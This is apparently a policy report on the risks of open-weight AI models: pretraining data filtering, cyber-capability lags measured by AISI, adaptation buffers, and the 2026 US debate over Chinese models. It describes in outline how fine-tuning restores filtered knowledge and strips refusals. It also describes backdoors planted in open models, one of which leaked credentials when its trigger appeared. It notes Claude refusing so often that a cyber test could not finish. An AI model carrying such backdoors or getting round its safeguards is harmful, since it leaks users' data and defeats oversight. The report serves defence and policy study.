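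Filtering also made the missing knowledge harder to add later. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training. Such safeguards are meant to suppress knowledge that the model already has, and further training can bring it back. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text restored the knowledge in models with those safeguards, but not in the filtered models.

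The result for gpt-oss probably differed because OpenAI left many biology documents in the training data. A model that sees half as many of these documents may still learn most of what they contain, whereas O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly every document their keywords identified. The two models OpenAI compared also differed in ways besides the filtering. Casper and colleagues caution that precise comparisons are difficult because developers often do not disclose how much data they filtered.

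### How much an attacker would have to spend

Resistance to 300 million tokens of fine-tuning is weaker protection than it sounds, because the fine-tuning took O'Brien and colleagues only about 17 hours on two processors. They acknowledge that anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They expect suitable text to be harder to obtain than computing power. The documents they used came from a research project whose datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and collecting truly dangerous material might require more expertise.

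That cost would stop a lone novice but might not stop a professional team, and one successful team could publish its altered model for everyone else to use. Filtering differs in this way from DNA order screening, because every attacker who orders DNA has to get past the screening separately.

### Dangerous text supplied by the user

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, with help from another language model, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract. A model connected to a search engine could find such papers even if the user didn't know about them.

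O'Brien and colleagues reply that in such cases the model adds little, since the user could search for the same papers. This is convincing when the user only needs a fact that the paper states plainly, but less so when a novice needs help understanding the paper or working out why an experiment failed, because the filtered model keeps its general ability to read and reason. Filtering hinders a trained biologist even less, since they already know which papers to supply.

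"Circuit breaking", extra training that disrupts a model's processing of harmful topics, partly closes this gap. It made the models worse at answering even when they had the abstract. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false biology, but this did not convincingly improve on filtering and sometimes raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions.

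A closed-weight model's ability to use supplied text can be an advantage. Its developer could train it on filtered data and connect it to a database of sensitive papers only for vetted users. With an open-weight model, anyone can connect such a database.

### Larger trials, and the difficulty with cyber skills

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) extended the method to models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Filtering out viral proteins made the models worse at predicting such proteins without harming their performance on others. The models ranged from 35 million to 3 billion parameters, and the larger ones tended to lose more of their ability to predict viral proteins. This is encouraging for specialised biological tools, which developers usually release with open weights.

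*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) went beyond filtering by suppressing a subject while the model learned everything else. In a test on medical knowledge with a 1-billion-parameter model, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text to restore normal performance as after filtering alone. Computing is cheap enough that the extra training might not deter anyone, but finding 20 times as much specialist text could be a serious obstacle.

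All of these models are far smaller than gpt-oss-120b, and Casper and colleagues leave open whether larger models need more extensive filtering. A larger model may learn more from the few hazardous documents that a filter misses. The protein results suggest the opposite, but they may not apply to models trained on ordinary text.

Filtering suits biology because much of the dangerous knowledge is precise and appears in a small share of documents. It works less well against tendencies such as toxic language, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model can show them without special knowledge. A developer can remove papers on enhancing viruses and still have a useful assistant for lawyers or programmers. The assistant would be less useful to virologists, however, and a keyword filter also discards harmless documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026)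 explores filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents.

Harmful cyber skills are much harder to separate from useful ones. A programmer who wants to repair a flaw has to find it and understand how an attacker would exploit it, so text that teaches defence also teaches attack. In the gpt-oss tests, the model failed at hacking mainly because it was poor at planning and using tools, and developers are trying to improve those abilities for ordinary customers. Removing hacking manuals from the training data would not stop that improvement, and removing most text about code would ruin the model as a programming assistant. Casper and colleagues list separating offensive from defensive skills as an unsolved problem.

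### The state of safeguards built into weights

Tse and colleagues regard filtering as one of the strongest defences for open-weight models, but advise against relying on it alone. Researchers still do not know which training documents produce which abilities, so a developer cannot be sure that a filter has removed enough. Most other built-in safeguards are weaker. O'Brien and colleagues cite studies in which several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, defeated earlier tamper-resistance methods.

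*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* summarises the four layers of safeguards in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*: measures during training, measures when the model goes into use, monitoring afterwards, and the resilience of society. An open release largely removes the protection of filters and monitoring, so protection then depends mostly on training and resilience. For cyber skills, it depends mainly on resilience, because developers cannot yet filter the training data without losing useful abilities.

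Wallace and colleagues write that even small open models may reach the High threshold if progress continues at a similar rate. They call for new ways to prevent harmful fine-tuning and for broader investment in protecting society against biological and cyber threats.

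## Cyberattacks with open models that trail the best closed ones by months

Because filtering does not yet work for cyber skills, protection against hacking with open-weight models depends mostly on how well people defend their computers and on how much warning they get. So far, the strongest cyber skills have appeared first in closed-weight models, giving defenders some months to prepare before anyone could download a comparable model.

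### The harms and the attackers

The word "cyberattack" covers harms that call for different defences. A fraudster deceives a person and may never exploit a flaw in software. A ransomware gang breaks into an organisation's network, encrypts its files and demands money for the key. An attack on infrastructure disrupts a service such as power or water, which may run on old equipment that the operator cannot easily update.

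State hackers already have skill, money and their own tools, so an open-weight model mainly saves them time. Criminals often divide the work. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes a trade in phishing kits and ransomware platforms that has made attacks much easier for less skilled groups, including hacktivists, who attack for a political cause. If a model helps someone write such a kit, everyone who rents the kit benefits, even if they never use a model. Sellers of altered image models play a similar role for their customers.

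### From a flaw to damage

To hold a company to ransom, an attacker first needs a way in, such as a stolen password or a flaw in the company's software. To use a flaw, someone has to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. The exploit usually gives access to one machine, and the attacker then has to move through the network to the machines that matter, encrypt or copy the data, and collect the money without being caught. The company's defenders may notice the attack at any point.

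A model can help attackers find flaws faster, because it can read far more code than a person can. It can also reduce the skill they need to write the exploit. Models have been worse at moving through a network, which requires a long plan and constant adjustment, and they help little with laundering the ransom. Attackers can also skip the search for a new flaw and use one that the software's maker has already fixed, if the victim has not installed the fix.

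The security company Irregular ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, on its own machines. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model did better on bounded technical tasks than on multi-stage attacks or open-ended research on real targets. Risky Business, a security news outlet, judged in its newsletter that attackers could not simply hand a whole campaign to an open-weight model, but that expert researchers were getting better at finding flaws with the help of one.

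Attackers who can already link the steps together therefore probably gain the most. A ransomware gang may be limited mainly by the working hours of its few skilled members. A model that speeds up each step would let the same people attack more victims, even if it never completed an attack alone.

### How the AI Security Institute measured the lag

Britain's AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first public analysis of the question, in July 2026. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, looked for closed-weight models with similar results, and counted the months between the release dates.

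It used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, from suitable for a technically minded beginner to requiring more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. The second was a set of simulated company networks in which the model had to carry out a whole attack. AISI gives detailed results for one of these networks, "The Last Ones", which has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Each model attempted it ten times.

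| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | Level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older |
| Simulated network | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |
| Estimated cost of one long run on a network | $46 | $1.19 |

AISI summarised these results as a lag of 4 to 7 months. That range describes GLM-5.2 well. DeepSeek V4-Pro must lag by more than 7 months on the simulated network, because it did worse there than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the best closed-weight models for cyber tasks when it came out.

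The evidence from the short tasks is stronger, because AISI had many more of them than simulated networks. GLM-5.2 matched the older closed models at all four levels, although the hardest level had only eight tasks. On the network, it kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. The difference matters to an attacker, who can take over the planning more easily than supply a missing skill.

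AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so a determined attacker might get better results from them. But the simulated networks had no defenders watching them and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there doesn't show that a model could successfully attack a well-defended company.

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, also rated GLM-5.2's cyber skills on par with those of Claude Opus 4.6, so two government bodies using their own tests reached similar results.

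### A short lag can hide a large gap

A lag in months depends on how fast the leading models are improving. In April 2026 two closed-weight models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that AISI had recorded. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, noted in a commentary on national cyber defence that Mythos could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks. GLM-5.2 came out two months after these two models and matched models from before the jump.

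If the lag of 4 to 7 months held, open-weight models would reach the April level between August and November 2026. AISI warns against reading its result as a forecast, because nobody knows whether open-weight developers can match that jump as quickly as they matched earlier progress.

British and American testers jointly assessed Kimi K3, an open-weight model released in July, on ExploitBench. This benchmark measures how far a model gets towards a working exploit for each of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs from web pages. The Decoder reports that the leading US models averaged 76.2 per cent. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but trailed the US models by a wide margin and failed at the hardest levels.

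This is consistent with the estimate of 4 to 7 months, because AISI's comparison measured how long open-weight models took to reach an earlier standard, while the test of Kimi K3 measured how far they are from the current one. Defenders can use the lag to estimate how much time they have left, but they need to look at what the best closed-weight models can do now to judge how bad attacks could become when that time runs out.

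### Refusals and criminal records

According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks, or the biology tasks with possible harmful uses, in tests by the non-profit SaferAI. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed-weight model, refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test. SaferAI put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in capability, but its cyber comparison with Claude Opus 4.7 relies on that unfinished test.

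CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits, but that the model seemed harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but usually complied after a few more tries.

An open-weight model that is months behind a closed-weight one may be more useful to an attacker who cannot get round the closed model's refusals. This matters most to a novice, because a skilled attacker can remove refusals anyway. Palisade Research removed them from a small version of Meta's Llama 3 in about five minutes, for less than a dollar.

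In RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (September 2026), George Balston writes that most documented criminal use of AI has so far involved closed-weight models, though he gives no count. He cites a Cambodian network that used ChatGPT for investment and romance scams, which OpenAI disrupted in July, and Anthropic's findings on the use of models to write malware and steal passwords.

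Much of this documentation comes from companies that can monitor their own services. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 criminal groups use closed-weight models and another 100 use open-weight ones. If the companies detect 30 of the first hundred and police find 3 of the second, closed-weight models account for 91 per cent of documented cases but only half of actual use. Criminals could also really use closed-weight models more often, because these models are better and need no technical preparation, and the records are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

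Closed-weight models help some criminals despite their safeguards, and the baseline for marginal risk should include this help. SaferAI's tests show how readily an open-weight model would assist, but not how many criminals ask it to. Police could reduce this uncertainty by recording which models they find on the computers they seize.

### What it costs to run a model privately

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argues that the most dangerous models will be too expensive for most people to run. He wrote Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* in April 2026, when others were warning about an open-weight equivalent of Mythos. An attacker would need the weights, software that gives the model suitable tools, and enough computing power to run it. Lambert guessed that a model like Mythos might have 8 trillion parameters, about eight times as many as the largest open-weight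 models of the time. Running it would take roughly 100 of Nvidia's H100 processors, at about $10,000 a day. He concluded that such a model would make the best attackers more capable but would not give every teenager the means to carry out attacks.

Lambert called these figures rough, and an open-weight model may not need to be so large. GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion parameters, while its successor, GLM-5.3, has 320 billion. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai considered even the smaller model capable enough at hacking to delay publishing its weights for two weeks. Balston estimates that Kimi K3 needs eight newer processors, which cost £31,000 to £34,000 a month to rent or £220,000 to £260,000 to buy. A successful ransomware gang could afford the rent, but a lone novice could not.

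Most users of open-weight models don't need their own processors, because hosting companies run the models and charge for each request. AISI used such prices to estimate that a long run of GLM-5.2 costs $46. The same run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At these prices, an attacker can afford many failed runs.

Attackers who use a hosting company give it account details, payments and requests, so hosting companies could restore some of the monitoring that developers give up when they release weights. Balston reviewed the published documentation of five prominent hosting companies and found that none described a compulsory filter on every request and answer. They may do more than they document, but an attacker can look for a careless one.

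Cost therefore does little to keep criminals from using an open-weight model, but more to keep them from using it secretly. A criminal with little money has to trust a company that could keep records, while one who can pay for private machines avoids that risk.

### When defenders need the same model

When closed-weight models blocked Hugging Face's investigation of the July 2026 attack, the company turned to GLM-5.2. Investigating a break-in requires examining malicious code and reconstructing what the attacker did, which can closely resemble planning an attack. The lack of refusals that SaferAI recorded in GLM-5.2 was therefore useful to the investigators.

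GLM-5.2 also did well in defensive tests. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* describes a test in which the security company Semgrep looked for a common fault that lets one user open another user's records. GLM-5.2 scored 39 per cent on a measure that penalises both missed faults and false alarms. Two set-ups of Anthropic's Claude Code scored 37 and 28 per cent, and Semgrep's own system scored between 53 and 61 per cent. The tools around a model can evidently matter more than which model is used, as Lambert suggested. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), GLM-5.2 costs roughly half as much to run as its leading US competitors.

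A security team that runs its own copy of an open-weight model can keep the records of an attack private, and nobody else can switch the model off. In June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to its model Fable 5, and a team that relied on it would have had to find a replacement.

These advantages do not prove that developers should publish every cyber-capable model. OpenAI and Anthropic let organisations register to use their most capable models for security work, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. If Hugging Face had had suitable access before the attack, it might not have needed an open-weight model. But organisations have to register before an emergency, and small ones are the least likely to have done so. Lambert objects more generally to leaving the security of essential infrastructure to the judgement of a single private company.

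### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, introduced the term "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). It is the time between a capability's first appearance in leading models and its wide spread, when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Bernardi and colleagues had made the general case for adaptation in 2024, and Toner's idea adds a deadline, which is when the capability becomes widespread.

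Toner opposes trying to permanently prevent dangerous capabilities from spreading, because any given level of ability quickly becomes cheaper to reach. A government can track the few computing centres able to train the most advanced model of the day. But to stop people from ever having a model that could help a novice hack a power grid, it would have to monitor more and more ordinary computers as the necessary hardware became cheaper. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year, until anyone with a large plot of land came under suspicion.

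An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University points out that controls on nuclear weapons required decades of diplomacy, inspections and even military confrontation, and that governments could enforce them to some extent because the weapons depend on enriched uranium. AI models have no comparable physical ingredient once the weights are public.

Toner still sees a role for governments. She supports short delays in releasing new capabilities, to lengthen the buffer, and better forecasts, so that preparation can start earlier. For cybersecurity, she suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building defensive tools with the best available models, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. She offers these as illustrations, since she is not a cybersecurity expert.

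Her argument is weakest when progress is fast. She wrote that open-weight models arrive months or years after closed ones, and AISI now estimates a gap at the short end of that range. She also warns that someone could find a technique that suddenly makes existing open-weight models much better at hacking, when the buffer for those models would already be over.

### A worked example: repairs before an open model catches up

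Suppose a new closed-weight model finds a serious flaw in a program that runs on 10,000 systems. The program's maker takes a month to write a patch that fixes it. The owners of 1,000 systems can never install the patch because their equipment is too old. Each month, the owners of the other 9,000 patch a fifth of those still exposed. These numbers are invented.

If an open-weight model that can find the same flaw appears after four months, the owners have had three months to install the patch. The number still exposed is 1,000 + 9,000 × 0.8³, or about 5,610.

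| Case | Time to install the patch | Systems still exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Open model catches up after 4 months | 3 months | 5,610 |
| Developer delays the open model by two weeks | 3.5 months | 5,120 |
| Open model catches up after 7 months | 6 months | 3,360 |
| Catches up after 4 months, but owners patch twice as fast | 3 months | 2,940 |
| Catches up after 4 months, but defenders get the closed model 3 months late | None | 10,000 |

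Doubling the monthly patching rate protects slightly more systems here than three more months of lag. The last row shows that the published lag can mislead, because it starts when a closed-weight model comes out, and that time does not help defenders who cannot yet use the model or benefit from someone who can.

Real attackers can compare the patched program with the old version to see what the maker changed, which may lead them to the flaw. Writing an exploit for a known flaw takes less skill than finding a new flaw, so an older open-weight model might be enough. Owners who have not patched could then be in danger from the day the patch appears. However, criminals have limited time and prefer victims who can pay, so they will not attack every exposed system.

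The example also depends on the defenders finding the flaw. They are likely to check widely used programs first and may never check custom software that only one hospital uses, so an attacker with an open-weight model could be the first to look for flaws in it.

### Which measures help against which harm

Early access helps most when it goes to people who maintain widely used software, because one patch from them can protect millions of systems. Z.ai's two-week delay for GLM-5.3 came with early access for security partners, but writing a patch and getting people to install it often takes longer. Months of early access to a closed-weight model help more, if enough defenders are included.

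Faster patching works against attackers whichever model they use. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) issued a call to action on AI-assisted attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, infers that the agencies no longer believe anyone can keep offensive AI skills from malicious users. If the agencies are right, money is better spent on defence. Some of it has to go to protecting systems that nobody can patch, which operators can do by disconnecting them from the internet, keeping backups and practising restoring the systems from them. Backups also limit what a ransomware gang can demand for encrypted files, though not for stolen ones.

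A developer can instead reduce a model's offensive skill before publishing it, as Alibaba and Tencent have done. This avoids giving novices a ready-made tool. But because attack and defence overlap, a model weakened enough to hinder attackers might not have helped Hugging Face. Attackers may also be able to train the skill back in. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss do not show how easily, because OpenAI had not first removed any hacking skill. And as long as GLM-5.2 is available, attackers can use it instead of a weakened model.

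Police can act against the people behind an attack. Britain's main law on digital surveillance, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, allows the authorities to obtain communications data and, with authorisation, to hack into equipment. In *Security Minister speech at the IPCO Conference*, Jarvis (2026) said that officials authorised more than 350,000 requests for communications data in 2025. Balston wants the government to clarify how the Act applies to open-weight models before criminals routinely use them in serious crime.

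Such powers are more promising against criminals who use a hosting company, because its records may link a payment to a series of requests. If the model runs on a private machine, police have to seize or hack it. Computer Weekly's *Why the UK needs to rethink the Investigatory Powers Act* says that there are no agreed procedures for official hacking, and that judges have had to guess what Parliament intended. Many attackers and hosting companies are also outside Britain, so the police need help from foreign governments to pursue them.

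Police and banks remain the main defence against fraud, because software patches can't stop people from believing a convincing message. Patching and backups do more against ransomware. Infrastructure operators would gain the most from a long adaptation buffer, because replacing a control system can take years and open models currently trail the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months.

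## The 2026 dispute over US companies' use of Chinese open-weight models

By mid-2026 the best open-weight models came from China, and many American companies had built products on them. In July, officials in Washington considered limiting that use. Supporters had several harms in mind, and a limit would prevent some of them much better than others.

### From Kimi K3 to the DeepSeek orders

The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*, the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost far less to use than comparable American models. Much of the dispute took place before anyone could download the weights, which Moonshot published on 27 July.

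On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had revived efforts within the government to restrict Chinese models. Officials had considered four measures in 2025:

- adding several Chinese developers to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American firms may not supply without a licence;
- publishing an official warning about Chinese AI developers;
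- letting companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches;
- using the Commerce Department's powers over supply chains against Chinese open-weight models.

Colleagues stopped all four because they feared stifling innovation. In June 2026 a government panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, as Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*.

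The White House then accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's model Fable by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and the Entity List were "on the table" for such cases. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) notes that officials made these threats while defending open-weight models in general. Moonshot denied the accusation.

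The industry letter in support of open weights followed on 24 July. By 3 August it had more than 270 signatories, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories argued that open weights let smaller organisations build on advanced models without training their own, keep prices down and prevent customers from being locked into one supplier. They conceded that altered copies are hard to trace, but thought relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. The letter does not mention China. In a separate letter that month, 179 founders and companies represented by the Little Tech Association asked the White House to preserve access to open-weight models from overseas as well.

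Dario Amodei replied for Anthropic on 27 July. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities were a public good. His two main fears were that authoritarian governments would build more powerful models than the United States, and that people would misuse powerful models or lose control of them. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would address neither fear. He proposed keeping advanced chips out of China, acting against large-scale distillation, and testing all sufficiently capable models before release.

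The administration retreated from broad restrictions, at least temporarily. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, says officials discussed barring US cloud companies from doing business with Chinese developers of open models, but turned to making American models more competitive after the industry objected. Unnamed sources cited in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* said officials told companies on 4 August that open-weight models would be exempt from the government's new voluntary testing programme. Zhou (2026) wrote in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation.

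The government did restrict its own use of DeepSeek. On 24 July, the day of the industry letter, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek products and other companies' tools built on them. DHS did not publish the order until October. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) describes parallel orders from the Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence.

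According to The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026), these orders also bar contractors from supplying DeepSeek products to civilian agencies or using them to carry out those agencies' contracts, and require contractors to report any they find within three business days. The DHS order does not restrict companies without federal contracts.

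### Four harms with different pathways

| Harm | Pathway | Would a limit on US companies' use interrupt it? | Other places to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by criminals or terrorists | An attacker downloads the weights, removes any safeguards and uses the model in an attack | Hardly. Attackers can run the model without a US company's help | Testing before release, defences against the attack itself |
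| Hidden flaws | Someone plants a flaw in a model, a company installs it, and the model leaks data or writes unsafe code | Partly. The companies would lose Chinese models but could still install tampered copies of others | Checks on a file's origin, limits on what a model can reach |
| Dependence on Chinese suppliers | Companies build on cheap Chinese models, and later versions become unavailable or come with worse terms | Yes, but by taking away the cheap models at once | Competitive alternatives, products that can switch models |
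| Chinese state power | Developers obtain chips and copy US models, and the state uses the results for war or repression | Hardly. The state can use the models whatever US companies do | Chip controls, measures against distillation |

These answers assume that a limit would stop American companies from using the models. Adding a developer to the Entity List might not stop them, because the list controls what Americans supply to a foreign firm, not what they download from it. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, is already on the list, but the American coding tools Cursor and Windsurf have integrated its models, and Hugging Face used its GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in.

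### Misuse by criminals and terrorists

Chinese models have weak safeguards. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an essay by a former State Department official, reports that when CAISI asked a DeepSeek model to help with hacking and online fraud, the model never refused. Similar American models refused almost all such requests.

A limit on American businesses would not keep such a model from criminals because, as Amodei pointed out, malicious users are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. A limit would also have stopped Hugging Face's investigators from using GLM-5.2.

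A ban on hosting would do somewhat more. Criminals without their own processors could no longer run the models through American cloud companies, though they could move to foreign ones whose records US police would struggle to obtain. If Hugging Face also had to delete the weights, casual users would have more trouble finding them, as happened when Civitai banned models of real people. Neither measure would do much to stop a professional gang.

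### Hidden flaws in installed models

Hidden flaws in a model harm the company that installs it. The main worry is a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as a phrase in a file. The original developer could plant one, or someone else could add one to a copy and redistribute it.

Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in a small version of Alibaba's Qwen, using a public dataset and a rented processor. When the researchers ran the model inside OpenAI's coding tool Codex, it disclosed a project's credentials as soon as the trigger appeared. They thought almost nothing that companies currently run would detect this.

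Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor in the built-in memory that some newer models use to retrieve learned information. In one experiment, they changed only about 0.02 per cent of the parameters.

Both teams showed that an outsider can tamper with a published model. They worked on Chinese models, but they did not show that Alibaba or any other Chinese developer had hidden anything in them. An outsider could probably do the same to an American open-weight model, and a limit on Chinese models would not stop a company from installing the altered version.

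Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal a backdoor. If its trigger appears by chance in one request in a million, a company that tries 10,000 ordinary requests has about a 1 per cent chance of finding it (1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01). But an attacker who knows the trigger can put it in a document that the model will read.

In a joint guidance paper, Microsoft and NVIDIA tell companies to "establish provenance before behavior". Provenance here means where a file came from and whether anyone has changed it. A developer can cryptographically sign the weights when it publishes them, and a company can check the signature after downloading them. The check fails if anyone has altered the file in between. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to record an unsigned model's integrity as an open risk.

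A valid signature shows that a file is the one the developer published, but not that it is free of flaws. F5 Labs, a security research group, notes that developers of Chinese open-weight models mostly do not disclose their training data, and that no outsider can vouch for how the models were trained. It adds that American and European open-weight models have security limitations too.

The file itself can also be dangerous. Developers have often distributed models in a format called Pickle, which can run code when loaded, so an attack can begin before anyone uses the model. F5 Labs warns against treating a hosting site's scans as proof that a file is safe.

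Companies can reduce the damage from a flaw they have not found. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend filtering a model's inputs and outputs, restricting its access to other systems and having people supervise it. For example, a coding assistant without access to a project's credentials cannot leak them, even if someone has altered its weights.

### The case for restricting by country of origin

Some evidence suggests that the models Chinese developers publish have flaws. CrowdStrike, a security company, found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe vulnerabilities when a prompt mentioned subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. This could be an unintended side effect of training the model to follow the party line. CAISI also found Chinese models more vulnerable to instructions that attackers hide in text the models read.

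The DHS order relies on weaker evidence about the weights. DHS argues partly that DeepSeek collects users' data and stores it in China, where the government can demand it. This applies to DeepSeek's own app and online service, but a company that runs the weights on its own hardware sends no data to DeepSeek. DHS also said the models might contain malware, but the research it cited found flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app, according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026). CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* notes that some of the privacy concerns could also apply to American models.

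A stronger argument for restriction is that backdoors are hard to find. If testing can't rule one out, a buyer has to consider who made the model and what pressure they are under. In June 2024 the Commerce Department prohibited products from the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, regardless of how well they worked, because Russian law compelled the company to cooperate with the intelligence services and its software had privileged access to customers' machines. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes similar powers for Chinese models.

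The comparison with antivirus software is closest when a Chinese company hosts the model. Antivirus software keeps receiving updates from its maker, whereas downloaded weights stay the same unless the user replaces them. A Chinese developer would have to build any backdoor into those weights before release, and anyone investigating later could examine the same file.

The essay opposes a rushed ban, because a government cannot recall the weights and a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary. It recommends that the government first test the models, then turn the results into standards, and only then decide which models to restrict for which uses. A rule could cover only defence and infrastructure, but the essay warns that code written for a start-up may later end up with a defence contractor.

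Cloud companies could already do more of this checking. According to the essay, Microsoft is the only major provider that has publicly claimed to have tested a specific Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1. Microsoft now states in its documentation that it has not evaluated the models it does not sell directly, which include the Chinese open-weight ones. It leaves the risk assessment to the customer.

### Dependence on Chinese suppliers

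American companies mainly use Chinese models because they are cheap. Lindy.ai, a San Francisco start-up that makes AI assistants, was spending more on Anthropic's models than on the salaries of over two dozen employees. Moving to DeepSeek-V4 cut the cost of running its models by 90%, according to *As Washington restricts Chinese AI technology, American startups are picking up the bill* (Li, 2026). Li writes for Beijing Review, a Chinese state magazine, but the figures come from Lindy.ai's founder, who gave them to the American broadcaster NPR.

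In mid-2026 Chinese models handled about 61 per cent of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. This figure probably overstates the Chinese share of the whole market, because OpenRouter's customers can easily switch to a cheaper model. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that roughly 40 per cent of new modified models on Hugging Face are based on Alibaba's Qwen.

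The risk is that Chinese developers stop releasing new models or release them on worse terms. Kimi K3's licence already requires companies that sell access to models and have annual revenue above $20 million to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially. China may also restrict what its developers can publish. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the Chinese government proposed export controls on advanced AI in October 2026, with thresholds that include two trillion parameters or a place among the world's top ten models. Kimi K3 is above the parameter threshold.

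The Chinese draft would still let foreigners use certain AI services through apps and APIs. An American company that wanted the newest Chinese model might then have to send its data to a service in China. Today it can avoid that by running the weights itself.

A company that has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever the Chinese government decides, although the model will gradually fall behind newer ones. Companies outside the United States also have reason to worry about depending on American suppliers, because the June order that suspended Fable 5 kept most foreign users from using it until 1 July.

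The danger of depending on Chinese models is that American companies could lose access to them, and a limit on their use would end the dependence by causing that loss. Without a cheap substitute, Lindy.ai's costs would return to roughly their old level, and more companies would depend on the few American developers of leading closed-weight models. Axios described powerful American open-weight alternatives as "limited at best". Supporting those alternatives would reduce dependence on Chinese models without cutting anyone off, but it would take longer. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* argues that waiting is also harmful because Chinese models are already displacing American open-weight developers.

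### Chinese state power

Amodei is more afraid that China's government will use superior models for war or repression. Whether a developer publishes the weights makes little difference to that risk. He suggests that the most dangerous model may be one that a company trains in secret and gives only to the army and the security ministry.

American use could contribute indirectly by bringing Chinese developers money and customers. But a company that downloads free weights pays the developer nothing, so a limit would mainly affect fees for hosted services and for licences such as Moonshot's.

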